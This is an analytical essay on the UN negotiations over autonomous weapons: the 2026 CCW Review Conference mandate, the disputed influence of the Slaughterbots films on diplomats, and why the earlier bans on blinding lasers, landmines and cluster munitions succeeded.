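Governments came to the Review Conference with three main plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the GGE to negotiate a new protocol within a year. They argued that the members should settle their remaining differences during the negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion beforehand.

On 22 October, a larger, Irish-led group of 50 states also called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a *Guardian* report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The group included France, Germany and Italy, but not Britain. France and Germany had suggested a political declaration in 2017.

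The next day Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated a draft meant to be easier to accept. It kept the goal of a protocol but gave the negotiators until 2028. Løvold reports that Norway had asked that month for a strong mandate that covered prohibitions, and Egypt for a fixed deadline. Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year plan and told governments to reject any mandate that did not specify a protocol, calling such a mandate a "meaningless waste of resources".

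The American plan, dated 4 November, was for a non-binding text. The US government argued that states could update such a text as technology changed and could apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also said that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. These are serious arguments, especially the one about speed, since treaties take years to enter into force. But the plan allowed until the end of 2029 for a first version of the text, while the seven countries proposed to have a draft treaty ready in 2027.

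The table follows the comparison of official documents in 日本時事新聞.

| Plan | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer (Peru) | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted in November | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

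Russia did not offer a comparable plan and argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. According to JURIST, Russia cited its 2024 working paper, where it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

### How the word "negotiate" disappeared

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The final document records both failures without giving the reasons or naming a country.

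Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and got some of the story from delegates in the corridors because the meetings were closed. The account is therefore partial, but it is detailed and consistent with the final text.

Early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's plan. By Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words that somebody disputes. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs of 2023. Another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". From Friday afternoon the treaty's supporters tried one formula after another:

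1. They first proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", although few delegates seemed to know what that was.
2. The "framework protocol" became an ordinary protocol.
3. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
4. The presumption was gone from the next version, which mentioned only binding and non-binding elements.
5. At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
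6. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had vanished.

The fifth version no longer promised a treaty, so Russia could have accepted it and still refused to be bound. Russia reportedly objected to the verb and to the mention of prohibitions. Its chief delegate reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations, which could have been true or a convenient way to end the argument. The last concessions went to Russia, when the text already left room for the voluntary guidelines the United States wanted.

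Few people were pleased with the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling it a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might view it less positively. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said diplomats were "very slow". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Negotiators who had been up all night told NPR that the deal was better than nothing (*Killer robots*, 2026).

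### What the mandate decides

The GGE must now write a full document, whereas its old mandate was to produce only the elements of one. According to 日本時事新聞, which worked from the adopted version of the final document, the GGE's text is to specify the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons and explain how to carry them out. The conference formally endorsed the September report as the starting point.

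The group will meet for ten days a year. Its sessions in 2027 run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and the chair will report on progress to the annual meeting in November. The final report is due at the annual meeting of 2028. The conference also added one permanent post to the convention's small support unit.

The mandate leaves open whether the text will be binding. The GGE must recommend a legal form in its 2028 report and say whether the members should adopt the text as a protocol. It must also consider whether the law needs developing or whether states only need help applying existing law. The mandate does not require the text to prohibit any weapon, and does not settle whether weapons that target people should face stricter rules than those that target missiles or ships.

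The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward". It is one compared with 2021, when the members agreed on little more than two weeks of meetings. The group has two years to deliver a definite product, and it will start from a text that every member has accepted.

But when governments draft a document before deciding its status, those that fear it may become a treaty have reason to dispute every sentence as if it were already law. The resulting wording may be so weak that a protocol would add little to what the laws of war already require. The GGE must also adopt its recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it from recommending a protocol in 2028, as they blocked negotiations in 2026.

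## Did films and stunts move diplomats on autonomous weapons?

Governments readily acknowledge that campaigners got autonomous weapons onto the UN's agenda. The campaigners did this mostly through written reports and meetings, years before the first *Slaughterbots* film came out. That film drew press coverage and some diplomats watched it, but there is no good evidence that it or its sequel changed any government's position. The evidence that the films backfired is also weak, because opponents of a treaty were already calling the weapons futuristic before the first one came out.

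### Who put the subject on the agenda?

Governments almost unanimously credit campaigners with getting the UN to take up autonomous weapons. Delegations from the Global South often add in official statements that the campaign has influenced the talks. The near-unanimity is stronger evidence than polite thanks usually are, because it must include governments that oppose a treaty and have no obvious reason to flatter the campaign.

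The order of events is also consistent with advocacy having influenced diplomats. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its report on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. On 29 May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented his own report on these weapons to the Human Rights Council in Geneva. Twenty-four states discussed it the next day, according to a British parliamentary debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2013). Brazil and France suggested the CCW as a forum, and its member states took up the subject that November.

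Heyns must have already written most of his report when the campaign's robot walked across Parliament Square, five weeks before he spoke. Of the 24 states, only Britain saw no need for further debate, so the stunt had evidently not won over the British government.

The early argument also came from the reports. Russell thinks campaigners were wrong to concentrate on robots that kill civilians by accident, but says such accidents were one of the main concerns that led to the CCW's first meeting. *Slaughterbots*, which depicts deliberate massacres, came out more than three years after that meeting. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) records that 84 countries had given their views on autonomous weapons at the UN by February 2018, and that 44 of them had first done so in 2013.

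Even in the week of the film's release, most of the campaign's work was conventional. Its representatives met 14 delegations, including those of Russia, Britain and the United States. They presented new studies from PAX and Article 36 and handed out answers to common questions, and delegates could read six issues of a newsletter. Any of these could have made a delegate more worried about autonomous weapons. Carpenter's interviews don't help to separate their effects, because she was studying campaigners.

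### Did the first film win new supporters?

Russell showed *Slaughterbots* on 13 November 2017, the first day of the GGE's first session, at a lunchtime briefing in the same building as the talks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had used *States convene to discuss killer robots* to invite delegates and journalists. Russell says in Zeta Alpha's *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived* that "a whole bunch of ambassadors" were in the audience, so some of the diplomats in the talks probably saw the film.

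That morning the campaign counted 19 countries in favour of a ban, according to *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems* (Wareham, 2017). By Friday it counted 22. Common Dreams reported the film and the three new supporters in the same article, and a reader could easily have concluded that the film led to the new support.

The film did not persuade Iraq, and it probably did not persuade Brazil. Acheson (2017) reports in *Confronting reality* that both spoke in Monday morning's general debate, and the screening was not due to start until 13:15. Diplomats could have seen the film online a little earlier, but governments don't change their policy on a weapon in a few hours. Brazil had been interested since 2013, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) had written to it in April asking it to join the 19. That letter came early enough to persuade Brazil, though it may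 not have done so.

Brazil's case is slightly less clear than Iraq's. Acheson quotes Brazil as asking on Monday for "a new legally binding instrument", which need not mean a complete ban. Acheson's report on Thursday's session, *In pursuit of the unizonk* (2017), names Brazil and Uganda as the latest countries to support a ban explicitly. Brazil may therefore have hardened its wording after the screening, though it was already moving towards supporting a ban.

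Uganda was the only one of the three to clearly declare its support afterwards. On Thursday it asked why states were not listening to the expert panellists, and said they already knew enough to ban the weapons. It also asked where armies were likely to test them without a ban. Russell, one of those panellists, had told the official session on Monday afternoon that autonomous weapons would be cheap weapons of mass destruction. He may well have influenced Uganda, but Uganda cited the experts' testimony rather than the film.

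The table, based on Wareham's list, shows when each country first called for a ban.

| Meeting | New supporters of a ban | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council, May 2013 | Pakistan | 1 |
| CCW experts, May 2014 | Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See | 5 |
| CCW experts, April 2015 | Bolivia, Ghana | 7 |
| CCW annual meeting, November 2015 | Palestine, Zimbabwe | 9 |
| CCW experts, April 2016 | Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico, Nicaragua | 14 |
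| CCW Review Conference, December 2016 | Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru, Venezuela | 19 |
| GGE, November 2017 | Brazil, Iraq, Uganda | 22 |

Countries announced their support at meetings, so a few would probably have joined the list in November 2017 even without the film. Three did, fewer than at either meeting in 2016. Only eight more had joined by March 2020, bringing the total to 30, whereas ten had joined in 2016 alone. The keenest governments probably joined early, so the slower growth doesn't prove that the film was useless. But if the film had made a large difference to this list, there should be some sign of a surge.

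That week the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, came out in favour of a binding instrument. This was a bigger change, and it also came too early. Venezuela announced it on the bloc's behalf as the first speaker on Monday, judging by the order of statements in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017). The bloc had submitted a working paper before the meeting began.

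Acheson's reports on Monday, Wednesday and Thursday mention no delegation that cited the film. These summaries could have omitted a passing reference, but Acheson's organisation sat on the campaign's steering group and would probably have been glad to report a government's praise.

China came closest to the film's tone. On Wednesday it described a future of "fearless" machines and more frequent wars, as Acheson (2017) recounts in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*. It was describing robot armies, however, rather than the film's swarms of assassins. Although China seemed alarmed by this prospect, the next day it opposed any concrete outcome for the time being and complained that some delegates were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys.

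The campaign had asked for at least four weeks of talks in 2018 and got two, under the old mandate. Its complaints had one small effect. After it called 2017 a "lost year", officials moved the next session from April to February, but the chair moved it back less than three weeks later. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* reports that the August session ended at 1.15 in the morning with a single recommendation, to continue the existing mandate.

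One set of figures does fit an effect of the film. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted how many states raised the subject at the General Assembly each year:

| 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23 | 32 | 36 | 34 | 49 | 42 |

The film came out just after the October 2017 debate, and the number of states raising the subject jumped to 49 in the next debate. The film may have contributed, but 2018 was also the year of two GGE sessions and the treaty proposal from Austria, Brazil and Chile. The count also includes states that oppose a treaty.

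The film's effect on the press is much clearer. Wareham calls it "central" to the coverage of the two weeks of meetings, and several news sites built their stories around it. Reporters were already interested because, a week earlier, AI researchers in Australia and Canada had written to their prime ministers, asking each to make their country the twentieth to support a ban. Neither country did, and Australia told the meeting on Monday that a treaty would be premature.

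### What did the chair think of it?

At the end of the week, Amandeep Gill, the Indian disarmament ambassador who chaired the talks, told reporters that "the robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge." People have often taken this as a reply to *Slaughterbots*. Digital Trends' *'Slaughterbots' video is a real plea from scientists* opened with the quotation and then turned to the film, and The Verge's *Inside the United Nations' effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (2018) said he was trying to calm the hysteria over drone armies.

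The news agency AFP gave a different context in *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017), reporting that Gill was answering criticism of the talks' slow pace. He added that people should be careful about "emotionalising or dramatising this issue". AFP didn't mention the film, and The Independent also linked this second remark to the criticism of the pace. Gill may have had the film in mind, since it was in the news, but none of his reported remarks that day mention it.

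Gill was more direct in an interview with The Verge the following August. The interviewer asked whether the talks were about the Terminator or "tiny autonomous drones exploding on people's heads", a fair description of *Slaughterbots*. Gill replied that he didn't think such images were "very helpful" for an advanced conversation, and later said that "making policy out of fear is not a good idea". He thought it better to ask how people might lose control of a system. He found the C-RAM, an American gun that shot down incoming rockets and mortar shells in Iraq, a useful example because delegates could discuss how much control its operators really had.

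Gill's negative response is the most direct evidence of how a diplomat at the talks reacted to the film's imagery. But he had to keep about 125 governments in the talks, some of which disliked the whole subject, and a chair in that position would play down almost any frightening film. He was not simply defending delay, either. When delegates complained in 2017 that the draft report lacked ambition, he said that as India's representative he shared their disappointment.

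### Did dramatic images help the opponents?

Some people sympathetic to arms control worry that films and stunts moved diplomats away from a treaty. If a campaign presents its subject as a science-fiction film, governments that oppose a treaty can dismiss the subject as science fiction. Russell says Russia's ambassador did this in Geneva in 2017, asking angrily, "Why are we discussing science fiction?"

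Russell may have misremembered some details. His essay says a Turkish company had unveiled the Kargu drone earlier that year, but he told Zeta Alpha that it did so three weeks after the ambassador's remark. Acheson's report, published the next day, supports the main point, since it says Russia argued on Monday that autonomous weapons were still too far from deployment. On Wednesday Israel cited their "futuristic nature" as a reason to go slowly.

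But opponents could make this argument without the film. A year before the film, Kane (2016), who had until recently been the UN's disarmament chief, complained in *The Debate Around Autonomous Weapons Systems* that discussions of AI revolved too often around the "sensationalist threat" of killer robots from films and games. Opponents could also delay the talks by arguing over definitions. Some delegations regarded the demand for a definition as "a sort of filibuster", according to ICT4Peace's *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Chile responded to the claim that the weapons didn't exist by saying that, in that case, nobody should mind banning them.

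By November 2026, one of Russia's own drones had reportedly picked a target in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, so Russia could hardly say that autonomous weapons were decades away. It argued instead that existing law already covered them, and it kept blocking negotiations. The timing argument was therefore probably not the reason for Russia's position, and a more sober film would not have changed that position.

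The film could have done more harm among undecided delegations, which might have decided that the subject wasn't serious. When the film came out, Lee warned in *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?* that it risked causing "panic and distress". But Lee is an academic who studies the ethics of security, not a delegate, and nobody seems to have tested whether the film put any delegates off.

Publicity may also have given military powers a reason to keep talking but no reason to agree to anything. In her March 2019 *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, Wareham told the CCW of rising concern that these powers were using the talks to "placate civil society" and manage the press. She said the campaign's faith in the forum was "rapidly dissipating" and that the campaign would do more of its work in national capitals.

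### Did the sequel do any better?

The Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* on 30 November 2021 and timed it for the Review Conference that opened on 13 December. The GGE began its last session before the conference on 2 December. About 30 countries supported a ban before the film, and Russell still gave the figure as 30 the following spring. The conference agreed to little beyond two weeks of further meetings, and the main opponents did not change their positions.

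This is a harsh test, because two weeks is very little time for a film to change a government's policy, and most delegations probably had their instructions before it came out. The film also competed with other publicity. Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures that December and warned that small autonomous weapons might cost $5 to $10 each, so the price of one F-35 fighter would buy 20 million of them. He said that selling them freely would be "like selling nuclear weapons in Tesco". The British campaign group UNA-UK used the lecture to lobby around the UN meetings. If a delegation had changed its position that month, it would have been very hard to tell whether the film, the lecture or something else was the cause.

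Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) and *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* list who spoke at those meetings. Searching the speeches for references to the film might offer some clues, but no one seems to have published such a search.

It is easier to show that diplomacy influenced the sequel, because the institute took its demands from the ICRC.

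Russell did not claim that the films had achieved much. In 2022, after both had come out, he wrote that policy advocacy, public outreach and small expert meetings had "all yielded little progress so far". His assessment deserves more weight than the campaign's praise because he had originated the first film and had good reason to think well of it.

### Why did support grow later?

Brazil, speaking for 39 CCW members, backed negotiations on the existing draft in its *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Three observers, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand, joined the statement. Only ten of the 39 members had been on the campaign's list of 22 in 2017. Nineteen of the 39 were European, whereas the only European name on the 2017 list was the Holy See. The nineteen included France and Germany, which had called a ban premature the same week Russell showed his film.

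Part of the growth came from asking for less than a complete ban. In May 2021 the ICRC proposed banning some weapons and regulating the rest, and France, Germany and five other European governments followed with their own version in July 2022. The ICRC's proposal explains Europe's change of mind better than the films do, because it gave these governments something specific to agree to. But they did not adopt the ICRC's position in full, since their version would have banned only weapons that no army could use lawfully.

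Events on the battlefield must have mattered too. Brazil said in 2025 that rapid advances in military AI made the issue "ever more urgent". But war can push governments towards a treaty or away from one. A government that fears invasion may see the drones in Ukraine and decide that it needs them too. Among Russia's neighbours, Finland and Norway joined the 39, but Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine did not.

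Regional conferences probably helped with smaller countries. Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean governments in February 2023, and Sierra Leone hosted West African ones in April 2024. By May 2025 such meetings were prominent enough to get their own session at UN consultations in New York, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Nine of the 39 countries, including Uruguay and the Dominican Republic, are not on the campaign's 2018 list of countries that had spoken on the subject. A conference in their own region could have given them a reason to form a view. The hosts needed no persuading, though. Sierra Leone had told the GGE in 2017 that these weapons must never exist.

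The General Assembly's yearly votes may also have helped. A vote makes a foreign ministry choose a position, and a government that has voted yes in New York would find it awkward to say in Geneva that it has no view. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) objected that the resolutions aimed to "undermine the work" of the GGE. But governments may have voted yes because they already supported rules, in which case the votes reflected growing support more than they caused it.

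The films could still have had a slow effect. A junior official who watched *Slaughterbots* in 2017 could have been drafting a government's position by 2025, and might not have mentioned the film. The same official would also have read about the wars in Libya and Ukraine, and dates alone can't separate their influence from the film's.

Interviews might show whether the films moved diplomats. In the landmine case, a South African minister named an advertisement that had influenced him, and in the cluster-munitions case, a Norwegian scientist described the site visits that changed his mind. No comparable account has emerged about *Slaughterbots*, and nobody seems to have published a survey of CCW delegates about the films. Researchers could start with the Ugandans who spoke in 2017 and the French and German officials who worked on the change of position. They should ask what changed the government's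 mind before they mention any film. However, the memories are now nine years old, and some government files will stay closed for years. Britain, for example, normally keeps its files closed for about twenty years.

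## Why did the earlier bans succeed where these talks have not?

Governments banned blinding lasers because the major powers did not much want them. They banned landmines and cluster munitions by writing treaties without the powers that did want those weapons. The United States and Russia oppose binding limits on autonomous weapons, and either can block them because the talks have stayed in the CCW. The shortage of identifiable victims and the difficulty of defining autonomy have probably slowed the talks, but neither seems to explain the deadlock. A lack of publicity doesn't explain it either, since blinding lasers had much less than autonomous weapons.

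### Four weapons compared

The table describes each weapon at the time governments were deciding what to do about it. The entries on military value are rough, and soldiers disagreed about all four.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Almost none | Many thousands | Many thousands | Few, and hard to attribute |
| Clear definition | Disputed, then settled | Mostly clear | Disputed, then settled | Broad description agreed in 2026 |
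| Military value | Low | Falling for most armies | Moderate | High and rising |
| Breach of an existing legal principle | Unnecessary suffering, though lawyers disagreed | Failure to distinguish civilians from soldiers | Failure to distinguish civilians from soldiers | Depends on the weapon and its use |
| Public campaigning | Little | Very large | Large | Large |
| Major powers | United States opposed until September 1995, then all accepted | United States, Russia and China stayed out | United States, Russia and China stayed out | United States and Russia opposed, China ambiguous |
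| Forum and voting rule | CCW, consensus | CCW, then a separate process with voting | CCW, then a separate process with voting | CCW, consensus |
| Outcome | Ban on use and transfer, 1995 | Ban, 1997 | Ban, 2008 | Instrument of undecided status due in 2028 |

Four cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered. Even if the seven rows above the outcome had yes-or-no answers, they could combine in 128 ways, and the table covers at most four of those. The cases also influenced one another, since the same organisations worked on several of them and Norway followed Canada's example when it took cluster munitions out of the CCW. All three bans date from 1995 to 2008, so anything else unusual about those years could help explain them. The table has no clearly failed campaign to compare with the bans, because the talks on autonomous weapons could still end in a treaty.

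Still, if governments have banned even one weapon that had almost no victims, then victims are not always necessary for a ban. Blinding lasers are the most useful test case.

### How governments banned blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A strong beam can also burn the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and doctors cannot repair the damage. According to Arkin's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995), Sweden first proposed banning lasers as blinding weapons in 1973.

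*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) gives the fullest account of what followed. Doswald-Beck was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division and saw much of the diplomacy herself. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states that were interested in such weapons objected, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction, an image problem that autonomous weapons also had at first. The UN General Assembly was also indifferent when Sweden raised the subject there.

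The ICRC responded by holding four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991:

1. The first asked whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons and whether they would really blind people.
2. The second studied the technology and the medical effects in detail.
3. The third compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill one.
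4. The fourth brought together 37 officials from 22 countries, who attended in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether blinding was already illegal, but most of them wanted a new rule and thought the CCW was the best place for it.

This did not produce a treaty by itself. Many officials doubted that the law should limit injuries to soldiers in battle, and lasers neither killed people nor struck civilians at random. In 1993, France asked for the CCW's first Review Conference because of landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure kept open the possibility of a protocol on anything else.

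The ICRC feared that a few objectors would use the consensus rule to block a ban, so in September 1994 it published *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, an eight-page brochure that was easier to use than its thick volume of expert reports. The cover showed soldiers whom gas had blinded in the First World War. The ICRC had no comparable picture of laser victims, but most people could imagine blindness without one. The ICRC also answered common objections in a separate paper, sent staff to talk to governments and won the support of the World Medical Association and groups for blind people and veterans.

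All this advocacy led to some favourable newspaper articles, but the ICRC aimed it mostly at officials, doctors and politicians, and Doswald-Beck describes no mass petitions or street events. In August 1994, 12 of the 13 countries that spoke about the idea supported it, including Russia. By January 1995 it had 25 supporters, and the United States was the only delegation that opposed any protocol at all.

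When the Review Conference opened in Vienna that September, the United States had changed its mind and China, which had been noncommittal, said it was ready to negotiate. The committee on lasers met for four half-day sessions. On the evening of 3 October a few delegations agreed on the most difficult wording among themselves, and ten days later the conference adopted Protocol IV. Nearly 70 non-governmental organisations followed the conference, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, and there were international media campaigns against landmines. The delegates still failed to agree on landmines, although they banned blinding lasers, which few people had heard of.

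The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, even if they also have other functions. This narrow ban exempts incidental blinding when an army uses a laser against optical equipment. Campaigners objected that a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them and leaves the binoculars unharmed. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four others objected, partly because that would require inspections. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the protocol provides for no inspections or sanctions and allows states to develop and stockpile the weapons.

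The ban nevertheless seems to have worked. The United States cancelled its most advanced blinding laser, and Doswald-Beck saw signs that a Chinese company, Norinco, had withdrawn a similar product. The protocol entered into force in July 1998, and an undated UN treaty record on vLex, a legal database, lists 109 parties.

An ICRC press release reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* calls the ban the first since 1868 to come before a weapon reached the battlefield. This is nearly right, though British warships had carried a laser for dazzling pilots in the early 1980s. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier who lost the sight of an eye in the 1991 Gulf War after seeing a flash from an Iraqi bunker. The ICRC regarded him as one of the first known victims, but hardly anyone had heard of him, and no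 campaign was built around his case.

### Why did the United States change sides?

American opposition to a ban had looked firm. In a 1988 memorandum, which the ICRC reproduces in its legal casebook, the army's lawyers concluded that using lasers against people was lawful. They argued that a laser would not cause unnecessary suffering compared with other ways of wounding a soldier. In January 1995 the American delegate, Michael Matheson, said that a protocol would interfere with legitimate lasers and that this outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". President Clinton told members of Congress in February that the subject would distract from landmines.

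In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser weapons, many of them previously unknown to the public. Doswald-Beck says that the report, press comment and further contacts with the ICRC prompted a high-level Pentagon review. Senator Patrick Leahy, who also led the congressional campaign against landmines, had taken up the issue, and on 31 July he and 50 other members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. Arkin describes an "intense and often emotional" debate inside the Pentagon that summer.

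On 31 August the army ordered the first batch of a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. The next day Perry announced that the United States would give up lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support a treaty. The army had to cancel the order five weeks later.

The order of events suggests that the campaigners influenced the decision, or at least its timing. Doswald-Beck had an interest in crediting the ICRC and its allies, but the Pentagon probably would not have reviewed its policy so thoroughly that summer without them. They also faced weak resistance. The United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons without fully equipping any unit with one. The army had sent two prototypes to the Gulf War and used neither. When marines took experimental lasers to Somalia in early 1995, their commander, Anthony Zinni, forbade them to dazzle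 or flash-blind people. Perry found little support for blinding among senior officers, and one of his officials, Jan Lodal, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

The United States also had a selfish reason to support a ban. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser for sale, with a leaflet saying that it could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. American troops relied heavily on binoculars and other sights, which concentrate a laser beam, so they would be especially vulnerable if such weapons became common. Doswald-Beck says that the Chinese and American products also ended the indifference of many governments that had thought blinding lasers were a distant prospect.

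Finally, the treaty required the United States to give up very little. American negotiators based much of the definition on Perry's new policy, and together with the British they won the exemption for lasers used against optical equipment. Germany objected that soldiers were more likely to be blinded than to face war crimes charges for blinding someone by accident, but it did not get the stricter rule it wanted.

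Landmines are a good comparison because the president, the senator and the forum were the same. Landmines had far more victims and publicity, but American commanders still wanted them for Korea, and the United States stayed out of the treaty. The famous campaign against landmines therefore achieved less than a small campaign against a weapon that few generals wanted.

We may exaggerate how little the army wanted the lasers because we know it gave them up. It had planned to buy about 2,500 of the rifle-mounted model, and a general at its infantry school was still arguing for laser weapons in 1994. Lodal was also defending a decision the Pentagon had already made. But the unused prototypes and Zinni's order came before that decision, and they also suggest that the military had little interest in the lasers.

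### Did the campaign copy the wrong model?

In 2020 two German political scientists, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, compared the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons. They looked at how campaigners described each weapon, how they recruited and influenced people, and which forum they chose. Sauer belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, so he was criticising a campaign he broadly supported.

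They found little wrong with how the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recruited and lobbied. By May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, experienced leaders and the support of well-known scientists, and it had taught diplomats a great deal about the subject. But they thought it had copied the message and plan of earlier campaigns too closely, even though autonomy is a different kind of problem.

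Campaigners argued that autonomous weapons could not tell civilians from soldiers. The same argument had worked against landmines, because a mine can never tell who has stepped on it. But software may get better at recognising people, and each improvement would weaken the argument. Some autonomous weapons can also be used lawfully now, such as those that shoot down missiles at sea.

The campaign also asked governments to ban a category of weapon. Rosert and Sauer objected that autonomy is a function, not a category, which makes it hard to separate unacceptable weapons from acceptable ones. The earlier campaigns had simple messages about recognisable injuries: "blinding is cruel" and "mines maim civilians". "Killer robots" was just as simple, but it made the weapons sound futuristic and so less urgent.

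They also doubted that campaigners could soon repeat the landmine campaign's move out of the CCW. Only 30 states supported a ban, and Austria was the only one in the European Union. Canada and Norway, which had led the earlier treaties, were fairly quiet. Theories of how international norms spread suggest that about a third of all states, including some influential ones, have to support a new rule before many others follow.

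This account convincingly explains why the old arguments were a poor fit, but it doesn't show that a better fit would have produced a treaty. Rosert and Sauer chose two earlier campaigns that had both succeeded, so their comparison can't show whether other campaigns did the same things and failed. They acknowledge that they could not tell how much each part of a strategy mattered. The laser case also had some of the weaknesses they found in the campaign against autonomous weapons. Most governments at first thought the lasers were science fiction, and even the ICRC's experts could not agree that existing law prohibited them.

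Since 2020, campaigners have put more weight on moral objections and human control and no longer insist on a complete ban. Many more governments now want a treaty, but the United States and Russia have still blocked negotiations. A message that fits the weapon may therefore help win over undecided governments, but there is no sign that it moves those with the most to lose. The war in Ukraine happened over the same years as this change in message, so even the effect on undecided governments is uncertain.

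### Military value and great-power rivalry

Horowitz and Macdonald think military value may be the most important difference between landmines and autonomous weapons. By the 1990s most armies had newer ways to protect borders and slow enemy troops. But autonomous weapons might stop a swarm of missiles that arrives too fast for people to react, or keep fighting after an enemy has jammed their radio links. A remote pilot's commands can take several seconds to arrive by satellite, far too long in a dogfight. Radio also works badly under water, so an underwater drone has to make many decisions by itself.

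Rivalry increases the value of these weapons. A government might give up a useful weapon if it trusts its rivals to do the same. Without that trust, it will worry that they could cheat, which would be easy because software can make a piloted drone autonomous. Even governments that dislike autonomous weapons may then feel they have to buy them. *Stepping back from the brink* describes the present as an "arms control winter". Conditions for arms control were much better when governments banned blinding lasers. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed not to endanger each other's forces with lasers in peacetime.

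This explanation fits the behaviour of the major powers in all four cases. They accepted a ban on laser weapons, which they hardly wanted anyway, but the United States, Russia and China rejected the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the reluctant countries are again the ones that have the technology, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

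But a weapon's value to the major powers can explain who joins a treaty better than whether one exists. Other governments adopted the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions without those powers, and in 2017 they even adopted a ban on nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Campaigners can also change how useful officers think a weapon is. The ICRC's study of landmines and the tests of the M85 bomblet weakened the military arguments for keeping landmines and cluster munitions. Weakening the arguments for autonomous weapons would be harder. An army without landmines or cluster munitions has other weapons that can do much the same job, but an army facing heavy jamming has fewer alternatives to a drone that can finish an attack by itself.

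Fear of war also affects smaller countries, which matters for any treaty outside the CCW. Some of Russia's neighbours have left the earlier treaties, and other governments that would have readily supported a ban in 1997 may now want to avoid ruling out autonomous weapons.

### The consensus rule

Treaty supporters can make a strong case that the voting rule is to blame. If the talks had allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, as the Ottawa landmine process did, the majority that wanted a binding treaty in November 2026 could probably have started negotiations.

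Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. This is true only if we exclude the 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions.

The CCW can ban a weapon by consensus, as it did with blinding lasers. It has considered banning all four of these weapons, and lasers were the only one that no major power was determined to keep. If Perry had kept the old policy for two more months, the conference would probably have failed on lasers as well as landmines. The consensus rule is harmless when all the major powers agree, but when they don't, one government can stop everyone else.

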